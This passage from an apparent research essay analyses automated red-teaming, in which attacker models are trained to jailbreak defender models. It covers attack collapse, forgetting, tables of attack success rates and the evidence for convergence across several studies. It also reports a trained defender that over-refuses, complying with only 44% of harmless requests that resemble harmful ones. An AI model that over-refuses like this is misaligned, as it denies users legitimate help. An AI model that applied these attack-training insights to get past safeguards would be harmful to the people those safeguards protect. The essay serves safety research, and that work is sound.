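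GPT-Red could test its draft attacks on GPT-5.6 during the exercise, which made the exercise a harder test than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red had trained against earlier models, and its weights did not adapt to GPT-5.6. Further training can make a large difference. KataGo's patch, for example, stopped the old adversary only until that adversary trained further. To measure how exploitable GPT-5.6 is, OpenAI would have to freeze it and continue training GPT-Red against it.

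### Attack collapse and forgetting

Yu and colleagues study two ways attacker-defender training can go wrong. The attacker may come to rely on a few strategies, which they call attack strategy collapse. The defender may become vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to resist, which they call adversarial forgetting. Each can make the other worse, because a defender that faces only a few strategies isn't trained against the rest.

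To define collapse, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, 120 cells in all. If $p_b$ is the share of attacks in cell $b$, the attacker has collapsed when

$$\frac{-\sum_b p_b\ln p_b}{\ln 120}<\tau$$

for some chosen threshold $\tau$, with most attacks concentrated in a few cells. The left side is 1 if the attacks are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall in one cell.

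Forgetting compares the defender at two times. Take the attacks that worked at time $t_0$, and let $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ be the success rate of attack $x$ against the defender at time $t$. The amount of forgetting is the average of

$$\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)$$

over these attacks. This definition misses the most natural case of forgetting. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time in round 1, 5% in round 5 and 85% in round 10. The defender has lost almost everything it learned, but the formula gives −5 points and registers no forgetting. Comparing round 10 with the lowest rate reached so far would give 80 points.

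The paper's training method, DACE, is designed to prevent both problems. The attacker earns a bonus for attacks in cells that past successful attacks have rarely used. The defender trains partly on new attacks and partly on a pool of old ones, favoring old attacks that still seem to work or that it has rarely retested. An attack leaves the pool once the defender has resisted it often enough. For example, an attack that worked once and then failed three times in quick succession would be removed. Removing these attacks concentrates training on current weaknesses, but the defender might later forget how to resist them.

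By the study's own definition, DACE's attacker collapsed almost as much as MAGIC's. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks reached 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's, but DACE used many of its cells only rarely. The entropy measure was therefore similar, at 0.72 for DACE and 0.71 for MAGIC, which is about what either would score if its attacks were spread evenly over 30 cells. The pool of old attacks was much more varied, at 0.90, so the defender may have benefited more from the pool than from the variety of new attacks.

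The larger difference was in the attackers' strength. Yu and colleagues tested them on 600 harmful requests, against four models that neither had trained with and against the defenders they had trained with:

| Attacker | Success against four unseen models | Success against its own defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% (MAGIC's), 10.3% (DACE's) |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
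| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 5.3% |

Between steps 150 and 300, MAGIC's attacker became much weaker against every unseen model and ended up worse than a model with no attack training. Its success rate against its own defender also fell, and someone watching only the training run could easily have thought the defender was improving.

The last column also gives direct evidence against equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no other attacker does better against the defender than the attacker the defender trained with. The untrained attacker succeeded more than twice as often against MAGIC's defender as MAGIC's final attacker did, and nearly twice as often against DACE's defender as DACE's final attacker did. The test used a different judge from training and counted only harmful answers, whereas training also rewarded the attacker for causing needless refusals, so the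 test does not measure exactly the game the models played. However, the differences in success rate are too large to be sampling error.

DACE's cross-play matrix shows steady progress, with little sign of forgetting and no sign of a cycle. Later defenders resisted earlier attackers at least 98% of the time. Each attacker and defender also did better than its predecessors against any given opponent.

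Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found a similar loss of variety in their attackers. They trained with GRPO, which MAGIC and DACE also use. GRPO has the model make several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Two recently proposed remedies did not solve the problem, and the researchers suspect that the loss of variety leaves the defender less prepared for unfamiliar attacks.

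### Convergence or a weakening attacker

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is a good case for examining what shrinking gains mean. The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for three rounds, then tested each round's defender against five attack methods it had not trained on. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a harmful answer scores higher the more convincing and specific it is.

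| | Harmfulness under the five outside methods | Trained attacker's raw success rate | Harmfulness of the answers it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 0.47 |
| Round 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 0.24 |
| Round 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 0.22 |

Markasserithodi and colleagues call the shrinking improvements the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game. The defender did improve, since the outside methods did not weaken along with the trained attacker. Some slowing is unavoidable because the score cannot fall below zero, but the share of the remaining harm that each round removed also fell, from 43% to 40% to 29%. We would expect that decline if the defender learned less from each successive round of attacks, whether or not it was close to equilibrium.

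The attacker avoided refusals more and more often, but the answers it obtained became much less harmful. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that as the defender hardened, the attacker could no longer both get past it and preserve the intent of the original request. Alternatively, the attacker itself may have become worse, drifting towards milder prompts that the defender had less reason to refuse and that produced little of use. The attacker's harmfulness score also levelled off at about 0.22, when it should have kept falling towards zero if the two had been approaching a safe equilibrium.

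Part of the improvement came from greater caution. After the first round, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it complied with only 44% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Its score on a general conversation test also fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10.

A weakening attacker is a natural result of this kind of training, even if the defender is good. Once the defender answers everything safely, every attack earns about the same reward, so the attacker has no incentive to stay skilled or varied. GRPO makes this worse because a group of attempts with identical rewards provides no learning signal. If each attack has a 2% chance of success and the reward depends only on success, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success at all. The attacker may then lose its skill, and the defender would no longer get the practice it needs to stay skilled.

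A fall in the attacker's success rate within a run is therefore poor evidence of convergence. In MAGIC, the attacker's success rate also dropped against unseen models, so at least part of the fall came from a weaker attacker. DACE's attacker, by contrast, grew stronger while its success rate against its own defender stayed low. But outside methods still beat that defender in 10% to 79% of cases, so the low success rate in training does not show convergence either. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the attackers also kept getting stronger, so a weakening attacker is unlikely to explain the defender's progress.

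Cross-play would help decide between the two explanations for CHASE. If the third-round attacker does worse than the first-round attacker against the original model, it has weakened. If it does as well or better, the defender's improvement explains more of the result. Neither outcome would show that the defender is near equilibrium. Testing that would require training several new attackers against the frozen defender, from different starting models and with enough early successes to learn from.
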